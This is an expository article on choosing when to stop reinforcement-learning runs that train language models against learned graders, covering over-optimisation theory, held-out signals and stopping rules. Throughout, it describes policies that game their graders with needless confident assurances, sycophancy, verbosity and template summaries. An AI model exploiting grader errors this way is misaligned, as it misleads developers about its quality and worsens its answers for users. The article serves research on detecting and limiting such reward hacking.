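# Early stopping against learned graders: when held-out signals stop tracking quality

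## Learned graders, held-out signals and the choice of when to stop

Early stopping means ending a training run while the training score is still improving and keeping a copy of the model from that point or an earlier one. It has long been used in supervised learning, where a model that trains too long begins to memorise its examples. Developers now also need it in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an optimiser updates the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. For summaries or medical advice, which no program can check, developers use a second model, called a learned grader, to score the responses.

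Learned graders make mistakes. Training a model against one often improves its responses for a while and then raises the score by exploiting the grader's mistakes, which can make the responses worse. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular training steps, and have to choose one. A stopping rule is a procedure, set before training begins, for making that choice from measurements. Such a rule is hard to write because training distorts the grader's score, which is the easiest measurement to monitor.

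### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions from medicine and science. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. For each prompt, such as a question about a diagnosis, the policy samples 16 responses, and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scores each one between 0 and 1. The GRPO algorithm then compares each score with the average of the 16 and adjusts the policy's weights to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less so. The procedure repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

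Only the scores reach the update. A response may have beaten the average because it explained the diagnosis correctly or because it ended with the kind of confident sentence that the grader overrates, and the update reinforces it the same way in either case.

The learned grader that supplies these scores is the training grader, and its score is the proxy reward.

### Reward models and rubric judges

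Learned graders come in two main kinds. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, added an output that gives a single number $r(x,y)$ for post $x$ and summary $y$, and trained it to minimise

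$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, the model assigns a 73% probability to the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so their zero point is arbitrary.

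A rubric judge is a general language model that reads the prompt, the response and a list of criteria, so it needs no preference data of its own. Gunjal and colleagues had another model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and label each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. For example, if a rubric has one criterion of each type, a response that meets only the essential and important ones scores 1.7/2.9, or 0.59. In a second version, which did best overall in their tests, the judge reads the same rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

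Reward models and rubric judges both make errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues added the out-of-place question "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, and their smaller reward model preferred the worse version about 66% of the time. For rubric judges, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the recorded exploits. Written criteria also don't fully determine what a policy learns, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing only the judge, with the rubric fixed, changed the trained policy.

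### True quality and its stand-ins

True quality is what the developers want from the responses. Neither graders nor people measure it perfectly. In the 2020 summarisation work, researchers who compared the same pairs of summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formalises this situation with a reward that nobody observes, a proxy calibrated on a finite number of pairwise comparisons, and a policy that maximises the proxy within a limit on how far it may move from its starting point.

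The gap between proxy and quality is hard to study because measuring it at many points in a run takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. A model used this way is called a gold grader. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then optimise against a small model and check the gold grader's score at any point. Such an experiment measures the gap between two models, which may differ from the gap between a model and people.

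### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually plot proxy and gold scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training raises A to 0.9. The divergence is then

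$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

If training pushed A all the way to 1, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and it could go no higher.

There are too many possible real responses to sum over, so developers sample some from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio. The values are also much larger. The two final policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. At 18 nats, a typical sampled summary is about 66 million times as probable under the trained policy as under the original one. However, this number doesn't measure the direction of the change. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift a long way without any change in either score, and that a small, well-chosen shift can change its behaviour a lot.

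Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a grader, but without any training. It draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely responses, A and B. If the grader prefers A, best-of-n returns B only when all n samples are B, which has probability $1/2^n$. With n = 4, it returns A with probability 15/16, and the divergence from the starting policy is 0.46 nats. Earlier papers, including those of Stiennon and Gao, took the divergence of best-of-n to equal $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 here. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound. In the example, the bound grows without limit, reaching 3.17 nats at n = 64, while the true divergence never exceeds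 $\log 2$, about 0.69. The two are close when every response is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

The standard defence against training too long is to score the model on examples it did not train on and stop when that score falls. This works against overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on training with human feedback, separates this from over-optimisation, in which the model does get better at earning the grader's score, but that score no longer tracks what the developers wanted. *Lecture 9* of the accompanying course adds that the score improves on the validation set too, which is the most important point for deciding when to stop.

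In a hypothetical run, a grader gives credit for correct content and also, by mistake, for any closing assurance that the answer is complete and checked. All figures range from 0 to 1.

| Training step | Proxy reward, training prompts | Proxy reward, unseen prompts | True quality, unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
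| 300 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The policy learns both to give better content and to add the assurance. The same grader scores both sets of prompts, so it mistakenly rewards the assurance on new prompts as well as familiar ones. The third column therefore rises throughout and stays within 0.02 of the second. A developer who looks for overfitting finds almost none, and a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score picks step 400 when it should pick step 200. By step 400, the responses are barely better than they were before training.

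Exploitation, meaning any gain in proxy reward through the grader's errors, begins before quality declines. Between steps 100 and 200, the proxy reward on unseen prompts rises by 0.08 and quality rises by 0.04, so part of the gain is already spurious although the responses are still improving. Over-optimisation is the later stage, after step 200, when the proxy reward keeps rising but quality falls. If the policy had only memorised its training prompts, the proxy reward on unseen prompts would have fallen and the ordinary stopping rule would have worked. Memorisation and over-optimisation can also occur in the same run.

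Random error in the grader is not enough to explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. For quality to fall, the errors must have some other structure, such as rewarding a feature that crowds out or damages what was good in the responses. In the invented run, the assurances might lead readers to trust claims that they should have checked.

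The contradiction between the last two columns also occurs in real runs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scored checkpoints on test prompts. In all four main runs, the training grader's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, even though a stronger panel's score had peaked midway through two of them.

Choosing a checkpoint by its rubric score on unseen prompts is still natural. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run on 402 prompts in which the mean rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the chosen checkpoint. That checkpoint may well be good. Its responses were a third shorter than before training, which counts against padding as the source of the gain. But a follow-up check that changed both the judge and the sampled responses was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the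 improvement depends on the judge.

### The summarisation experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave an early and unusually legible demonstration of over-optimisation in a language model. Their policies wrote summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit, and the reward had two parts: the reward model's score, minus a penalty on movement away from the starting policy,

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

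A smaller coefficient $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score. With one version of the reward model, a policy trained with a coefficient of 0.10 ended 3.8 nats from its start, while another trained with 0.05 ended 19 nats away.

To test how far policies could be optimised against that reward model, the researchers trained them with a range of penalty coefficients and asked labellers to compare their summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Labellers found that light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The experiment compared separate policies trained under different penalties, not checkpoints from a single run. It is still relevant to early stopping because Gao and colleagues later found that, in their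 setting, the penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would.

The appendix prints summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continues with a run of question marks and an obscenity, and ends with a plea for help. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow almost the same pattern, including the misspellings. Each summary keeps the rough gist of its post. Fresh posts would have given no warning, because the policy had found a template that fits nearly any post. The pleas for help also resemble the needless question that a reward model of the same size overrated, though that connection is a guess.

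According to the caption on the graph of these results, optimisation "eventually overfits". This would now be called over-optimisation, because people and the reward model disagreed about the same summaries. The problem showed up in a set of judgements that had played no part in the policy's reward.

### What developers can hold out

Any measurement of the policy that does not enter its training reward is a held-out signal. Developers can withhold four different things to get one:

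- **Prompts.** Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their posts. The training grader can score the policy's responses to such prompts.
- **Preference labels.** Lambert describes an experiment by Anthropic in 2022 that split the preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. The policy trained against one of the two, and the researchers scored it with both.
- **Graders.** A second model, or several, can score the checkpoints without ever supplying a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges from different model families.
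- **Outside standards.** People can compare responses directly, as the labellers did in 2020, or the developers can turn to questions with verified answers. Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

The four signals differ in cost and in how many of the training grader's errors they share. They can also be used together. For example, a second grader can score responses to prompts the policy has never seen, and people can check a sample of its scores.

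## What carries over from early stopping in supervised learning

The best-understood held-out signal is the validation set in supervised learning. Statisticians have proved why stopping training early helps, and engineers have compared rules for when to stop. These rules carry over almost unchanged to a policy trained against a learned grader, but the proofs carry over much less well because they assume that the labels, however noisy, are right on average.

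### Why stopping early helps a fitted model

Linear regression shows the effect most clearly. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and changes them step by step to reduce the squared error on the training examples. After a suitable change of coordinates the coefficients no longer interact, and each belongs to a separate direction in the data. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a direction measures how much the training examples vary along it. Let $\hat w$ be the coefficient that best fits the training examples in one direction, $w_t$ the coefficient after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ the step size. Each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining distance:

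$$\hat w-w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)(\hat w-w_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_t=\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\big]\,\hat w .$$

If $\eta\lambda=0.1$, then 20 steps fit $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of the coefficient. If $\eta\lambda=0.001$, the same 20 steps fit only 2%.

This order is useful because label noise does the most harm in weak directions. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best-fitting coefficient $\hat w$ differs from the true coefficient $w$ by a random error of variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$, which is large when $\lambda$ is small. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, express the expected squared error as a sum over directions. If $f$ is the fraction fitted so far, each direction contributes

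$$(1-f)^2\,w^2+f^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}.$$

The left-hand term is the error from signal the model has not yet learned, and the right-hand term is the error from noise it has already fit. In an invented example, the step size is 0.1 and $\sigma^2/n=0.01$. The strong direction has $\lambda=1$ and a true coefficient of 1, and the weak one has $\lambda=0.01$ and a true coefficient of 0.5.

| Step | Strong direction fitted | Weak direction fitted | Expected squared error |
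|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 88% | 2% | 0.26 |
| 223 | 100% | 20% | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 0.76 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 1.01 |

The best place to stop is step 223. Training to the end leaves an error of 1.00 in the weak direction, four times the error from ignoring that direction altogether.

Ridge regression gets a similar result without stopping early. It adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, with weight $\alpha$, and fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of each coefficient. The two methods roughly match when $\alpha=1/(\eta t)$. After 20 steps in the example, that gives $\alpha=0.5$, and ridge fits 67% of the strong coefficient and 2% of the weak one. For infinitesimally small steps, Ali and colleagues proved that the expected error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge under this matching. If each method uses its best setting,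 the ratio is at most 1.22 on average over a symmetric range of true coefficients. In one of their simulations, with 500 examples and 1,000 features, that ratio was 1.004. In policy training, the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues compared with early stopping has the same role as the ridge penalty.

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derived how the stopping time should depend on the amount of data. They compare two paths that start from the same point. Gradient descent takes the sample path when it trains on $m$ examples, and it would take the population path if it had unlimited data. The population path leads to the target function. The sample path usually leads to a function that fits the training examples exactly and does badly elsewhere. With a constant step size, the gap between the paths grows no faster than $t/\sqrt m$, while the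 population path's distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-r}$, where $r$ is larger for smoother targets. Balancing the two rates gives

$$t^*=m^{1/(2r+2)}.$$

For $r=1$, the stopping time is 10 steps with 10,000 examples and 20 steps with 160,000. More data delays the stop and makes it less valuable. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in a statistical theory of overtraining that, with very many examples, early stopping helps little even at the optimal moment.

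In supervised learning, a stopping rule may not need a validation set. *Early Stopping and Non-Parametric Regression* gives a rule that computes the stopping time from the training data, with proven bounds on the resulting error.

### Rules for reading a validation curve

Neural networks seldom satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, so engineers watch the error on a validation set instead. Real error curves are jagged, unlike the textbook curve that falls smoothly and then rises. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The best stopping point was epoch 205, only 1.1% better than stopping soon after epoch 45. *Early Stopping by Correlating Online Indicators in Neural Networks* (2024) also notes that a rise in the error on new examples doesn't always mean overfitting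 has begun.

Prechelt replaced judgement by eye with three classes of stopping criterion, and Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, evaluated 14 criteria from them. Let $E_{va}(t)$ be the validation error after epoch $t$ and $E_{opt}(t)$ the lowest validation error up to then. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest:

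$$GL(t)=100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)}-1\right).$$

The criterion $GL_\alpha$ stops training after the first epoch with $GL(t)>\alpha$.

A network that is still learning quickly may recover from a temporary loss. The PQ class therefore divides the generalisation loss by the recent progress on the training error $E_{tr}$, which Prechelt measures over a strip of $k$ epochs (five in his experiments):

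$$P_k(t)=1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t}E_{tr}(t')}{k\,\min_{t-k+1\le t'\le t}E_{tr}(t')}-1\right).$$

$PQ_\alpha$ stops at the end of the first strip with $GL(t)/P_k(t)>\alpha$. The UP class ignores the size of the changes. $UP_s$ stops when the validation error has risen in $s$ successive strips, meaning $E_{va}(t)>E_{va}(t-k)$ at the end of each. None of these criteria is certain to be met, so Prechelt also stopped any run that reached 3,000 epochs or whose $P_k$ fell below 0.1. In every case the developer keeps the weights with the lowest validation error, which usually come from well before the stop.

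Across 1,296 runs on 12 problems, the slowest stopping criteria produced about 4% less test error than the fastest and took about four times as long. Prechelt found no large advantage for any one class of criteria and recommends a fast one unless such small gains are worth the extra training time.

Developers can apply the same formulas to a policy by treating one minus its score as the error. In the hypothetical run with the closing assurances, the errors in true quality at steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 are 0.50, 0.42, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.47. The generalisation loss at step 300 is 5.3, so $GL_5$ stops training there and returns the checkpoint from step 200, which has the lowest error. If developers use the training grader's scores on unseen prompts instead, the error never rises, so no GL, PQ or UP criterion fires.

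GL and PQ cannot be applied directly to reward-model scores because they use ratios of errors, and ratios are meaningless when the zero point is arbitrary. A UP criterion uses only the direction of each change, so it works on the raw scores. Alternatively, developers can convert the scores into a win rate against a fixed set of responses.

### Why the validation score loses its authority

According to Prechelt, the validation error is an unbiased estimate of a network's performance if the data are representative. This requires validation examples from the same distribution as the cases the model will later handle, and labels from the source that defines the target. Developers must also avoid using the set too often, because each time they use it to pick the best of several candidates, the winning score tends to overstate that candidate's performance.

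A random split ensures that held-out prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Prechelt's results hint that other splits can cause problems. The GL criteria did very badly on the *building* problem, and one version of its data was the only set in the study that he split by date instead of at random. Developers who hold out their newest prompts may have the same problem.

Responses are harder to handle because the policy generates them, so they change with every update. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs of responses, which typically come from the starting policy or from other models. Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except for one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses, to which it gives an enormous score. At most 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the validation accuracy hardly changes. But best-of-n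 sampling with n = 1,000 returns one of these responses 63% of the time, since that is the chance that the sample contains at least one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many updates because it makes high-scoring responses more common. In regression, the noise is in a fixed set of labels, and training doesn't select new examples for their errors.

In supervised learning, the training labels, the validation labels and the target usually share a source. When the training grader scores held-out prompts, its scores share a source with the training signal but not with true quality. In the regression example, suppose that all the labels overrate the strong feature, so that they point to a coefficient of 1.3 instead of 1. After 20 steps the model has learned 88% of that error and 88% of the real effect, and both improve its score on validation labels with the same bias. Early stopping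 filters out weak patterns, so it protects a model from false patterns only if they are weak.

The same difficulty affects the argument about the two paths. In the analysis by Yao and colleagues, the population path ends at the target, and the only danger is that the sample path drifts away from the population path. A policy with unlimited prompts would follow its population path towards the responses that the training grader scores highest, whether or not they are good. More prompts would not help, and the formula for $t^*$ would give a later stopping time. Stopping early therefore helps only if the policy learns real improvements faster than it learns exploits. The summarisation experiment of 2020 suggests that this is often so, since light optimisation improved the summaries. But regression theory does not guarantee it, and an exploit that is easy to find and already common in the policy's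 responses could spoil a run from the start.

The training grader is an extreme case of reuse. With 16 responses per prompt, a run over 1,000 prompts uses 16,000 of its scores to update the policy's weights. A held-out grader that scores 20 checkpoints affects only the choice among those 20. That choice also introduces selection bias, but it gives the policy almost no chance to learn the held-out grader's mistakes.

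### Three parts of the gap

The gap between proxy reward and true quality has several sources, and different held-out signals expose them. Let $\hat r$ be the training grader and let $r_\infty$ be the grader that the same training method would produce from unlimited labels by the same labellers. Write $\hat r_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ on its training prompts, $\hat r(\pi)$ and $r_\infty(\pi)$ for average scores over all the prompts the policy might meet, and $q(\pi)$ for its true quality over those prompts, on the same scale. Then

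$$\hat r_{\text{train}}(\pi)-q(\pi)=\underbrace{\hat r_{\text{train}}(\pi)-\hat r(\pi)}_{\text{prompt gap}}+\underbrace{\hat r(\pi)-r_\infty(\pi)}_{\text{label gap}}+\underbrace{r_\infty(\pi)-q(\pi)}_{\text{residual gap}}.$$

The equation holds for any policy because the intermediate terms cancel. At step 400 of the hypothetical run, the proxy reward was 0.84 on training prompts and 0.82 on unseen ones, and true quality was 0.53. If a grader with unlimited labels would have given the responses to unseen prompts 0.70, the prompt gap is 0.02, the label gap is 0.12, and the residual gap is 0.17, and only the prompt gap measures overfitting by the policy.

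| Part | What would shrink it | A signal that reveals it | A signal that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt gap | More training prompts | The training grader's score on unseen prompts | The training grader's score on training prompts |
| Label gap | More labels from the same labellers | A second grader with its own set of labels | The training grader's score on unseen prompts |
| Residual gap | More accurate labels, better criteria or a more capable grader | Careful human comparison, or questions with verified answers | A second grader that learned from the same kind of labels |

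A second grader can reveal the label gap despite its own finite-label errors, because the policy has not trained against those errors and they tend to inflate its score less. Anthropic used this idea in a 2022 experiment with reward models trained on separate halves of a preference dataset. According to Lambert, gains on the reward model used for training eventually stopped transferring to the other one, at about 150,000 training samples. Because both halves came from the same collection, the split can show little of the residual gap. It can also understate the label gap. If neither half contains comparisons of some unusual kind of response, both graders have to extrapolate to score it, and two models with the same architecture and training may make similar errors.

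The residual gap is all the error that more labels of the same kind would not remove. Labellers may share a taste for confident prose, the grader may be too small to represent what they prefer, or the labels may never cover the kind of response that a trained policy writes. A rubric judge that was not trained on labels for the task has no separate label gap to measure, and any error beyond the prompt gap comes from the criteria or from how the judge interprets them.

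The theory doesn't show which part is usually largest. Lambert's possible causes of over-optimisation include a reward model's inability to fit preferences, its overfitting to the labels, and errors in training the policy. He considers it an open question which of them produce the observed failures. The answer matters because a developer who finds a large label gap can buy more labels, but one who finds a large residual gap needs a different standard.

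### Stopping the grader's training

Like any fitted model, a reward model can be trained for too long. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this creates a label gap, using an example with three possible responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. In each comparison, the labeller prefers A with probability 73%, so C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison.

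If the comparison favours C over A, it adds $-\log\sigma(r_C-r_A)$ to the loss. This term keeps falling as $r_C$ rises and never reaches a minimum, so training the reward model to convergence pushes $r_C$ infinitely far above $r_A$. A policy that maximises the score then always gives the worthless response C. With unlimited comparisons of both pairs, the estimated rewards would converge to the true ones, so the error comes entirely from the label gap.

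Stopping the reward model early prevents this, for much the same reason as in regression. Zhu and colleagues proved that after one gradient step from equal rewards, the difference in reward between two responses is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Suppose A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with C. A has 731 − 269 − 1 = 461 net wins and C has 1, so A is far ahead after that step. C can overtake A only after much more training because a single comparison changes the rewards slowly, much as the coefficient of a weak direction changes slowly in regression.

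The researchers found the same pattern in neural networks. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold grader to label pairs of responses from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained smaller reward models of 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters on those labels. With the usual loss, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two epochs.

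The classical conditions hold for this kind of training. The validation pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, the same labeller judges both, and the reward model doesn't influence which responses appear in them. Developers can therefore apply Prechelt's criteria directly to a reward model's validation loss. Zhu and colleagues selected their checkpoints on a large validation set and reported the loss on a separate test set, which guards against selection making the chosen checkpoint look better than it is.

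However, stopping the grader's training at the right time doesn't determine when to stop training the policy. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy of 125 million parameters against the reward model with the lowest validation loss, and the policy was over-optimising within a few thousand steps. That reward model was the best on average over the pairs in the dataset, but the policy could still move towards responses that the model got wrong.

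Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as the reward model trains. Each label starts at 1 or 0, for a win or a loss. After every epoch the algorithm moves it part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

$$y\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,\sigma(r_{\text{first}}-r_{\text{second}}).$$

If a comparison is rare, the model has barely learned it, so its prediction is still near one half, and the label moves toward that value before the reward can diverge. For common comparisons, the model learns faster than the labels move, and the rewards come close to their true values. In the neural network experiments, the gold score kept rising when the policy trained against a smoothed reward model.

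The result is encouraging for the label gap, but the experiment could hardly test the residual gap. The gold grader both supplied the labels and judged the outcome, so whatever the labeller preferred counted as good. Zhu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the way the usual loss handles rare comparisons, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that bias may also contribute. With human labels, bias could matter a great deal. If most labellers overrate a confident closing sentence, comparisons favouring one will be common, and smoothing largely preserves preferences learned from common comparisons.

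## A stopping rule with a worst-case guarantee

Classical early stopping assumes that labels are right on average, but a learned grader can err in the same direction every time. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that allows for such errors. The developer sets a bound on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true one, and the rule stops training before the first step that could lower any possible true reward within that bound.

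### Policies as points

The rule applies to Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, earns a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later steps less weight:

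$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The policy's expected total reward is then

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This formula is linear in the occupancy measure, so if the policy takes an action in some state twice as often, that state-action pair contributes twice as much reward. Expected reward is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because changing the probability of an early action also changes how likely the policy is to reach later states.

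The simplest case is a single prompt with a single response and no later steps, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each response. Suppose only three responses are possible: A is a good answer with a needless assurance at the end, B is a plainer and better answer, and C is wrong.

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 |

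Every policy corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same response. Larger decision processes have more dimensions, but the feasible set still has flat faces, and its corners are policies that never randomise.

### Why the path turns

Steepest ascent moves the policy in whichever feasible direction gains the most proxy reward per unit of distance. Suppose the policy starts at the centre of the triangle, where each response has probability 1/3. The best direction there is the proxy scores minus their mean, (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). The policy therefore shifts probability from C to A and B, with A gaining twice as much as B. Once C reaches probability zero, it cannot fall further, so the path turns and follows the edge of the triangle towards A.

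| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Edge | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

On the first leg, good answers replace wrong ones, and both rewards rise. On the second leg, A replaces B, which raises only the proxy reward. The grader's mistake is the same throughout, but it does net harm only once the policy has no wrong answers left to remove.

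Karwowski and colleagues show that this is the general pattern. While the policy is in the interior of the feasible set, steepest ascent moves straight along the proxy's direction, so any true reward at less than 90° to the proxy must rise. Each boundary it reaches turns the path further from that direction, and after any turn the true reward may begin to fall.

### The theorem and the rule

To measure the angle between two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues first project them onto the directions in which policies can differ. In the example, the projection $M$ subtracts the mean score, since adding a constant to every score affects all policies equally. If the angle between the projected rewards is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. The angle in the example is 28°.

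Let $R_1$ be the proxy and let $\theta$, at most 90°, bound its angle to the true reward. Call any reward within that angle a candidate. Theorem 1 states that a step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ lowers at least one candidate if and only if

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert MR_1\rVert .$$

The left-hand side is the slope, which is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. The rule stops at the first step whose slope falls below the threshold and keeps the policy from before that step.

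To prove this, let $\alpha$ be the angle between the step and the projected proxy, so the slope is $\lVert MR_1\rVert\cos\alpha$. A reward rises along a step if the angle between them is less than 90° and falls if it is more. A candidate's angle to the step can exceed the proxy's by at most $\theta$, so it is at most $\alpha+\theta$. If that sum is no more than 90°, no candidate falls. If it is more, tilting the proxy away from the step by $\theta$ produces a candidate that falls. The condition $\alpha+\theta>90°$ is equivalent to $\cos\alpha<\sin\theta$.

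If $\theta=30°$ and the projected proxy has length 1, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows three possible steps and the range of slopes for candidates of the same length as the proxy.

| Angle between step and proxy | Proxy slope | Lowest candidate slope | Highest candidate slope | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | Continue |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 | Continue |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 | Stop |

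On the 70° step, a true reward 30° further from the step than the proxy is makes an angle of 100° with the step, so it falls. A true reward 30° nearer would rise more than twice as fast as the proxy. The rule stops in both cases because the proxy gives no way to distinguish them.

In the three-response example, the edge makes an angle of 79° with the proxy. With $\theta=30°$, the rule therefore stops when the policy reaches the edge, where the true reward is 0.83.

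Along a path of steepest ascent, the slope never increases. If a later leg were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier leg to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier leg. The feasible set is convex and so contains that line, which means steepest ascent would have taken it. With other algorithms the slope may rise and fall, so the rule may stop too soon, but every step it has accepted is still safe.

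Karwowski and colleagues add a corollary that when the slope never increases, the policy the rule keeps has the highest worst-case true reward on the path. This seems too strong. The candidate reward that falls on the next step need not be the lowest so far, so the worst case can still improve after the stop. Theorem 1 supports a narrower guarantee, that no candidate reward falls on any step the rule accepts.

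The printed pseudocode reverses the rule's loop condition, so implementations should follow the theorem instead. In the preprint of the same title, by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), the loop continues while the slope is at or below the threshold, and the published version repeats the error. In the three-response example, the printed loop would stop before its first step and return the untrained policy.

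The loop also uses the raw proxy, whereas the theorem uses the projected one. This matters for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score in the example would raise the raw threshold to 1.44, nearly twice the slope of the first leg, so training could not begin even if the inequality were corrected.

### Tests in small decision processes

The experiments used artificial problems: grids with a goal, grids with a cliff, trees, and processes with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each problem, Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random. They treated one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, which gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of them, the true reward ended below its peak.

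That percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often learned graders fail. How the results varied with the angle between the proxy and the true reward is more informative. At larger angles, the drop tended to be larger (correlation 0.29) and the peak tended to come earlier (correlation −0.34).

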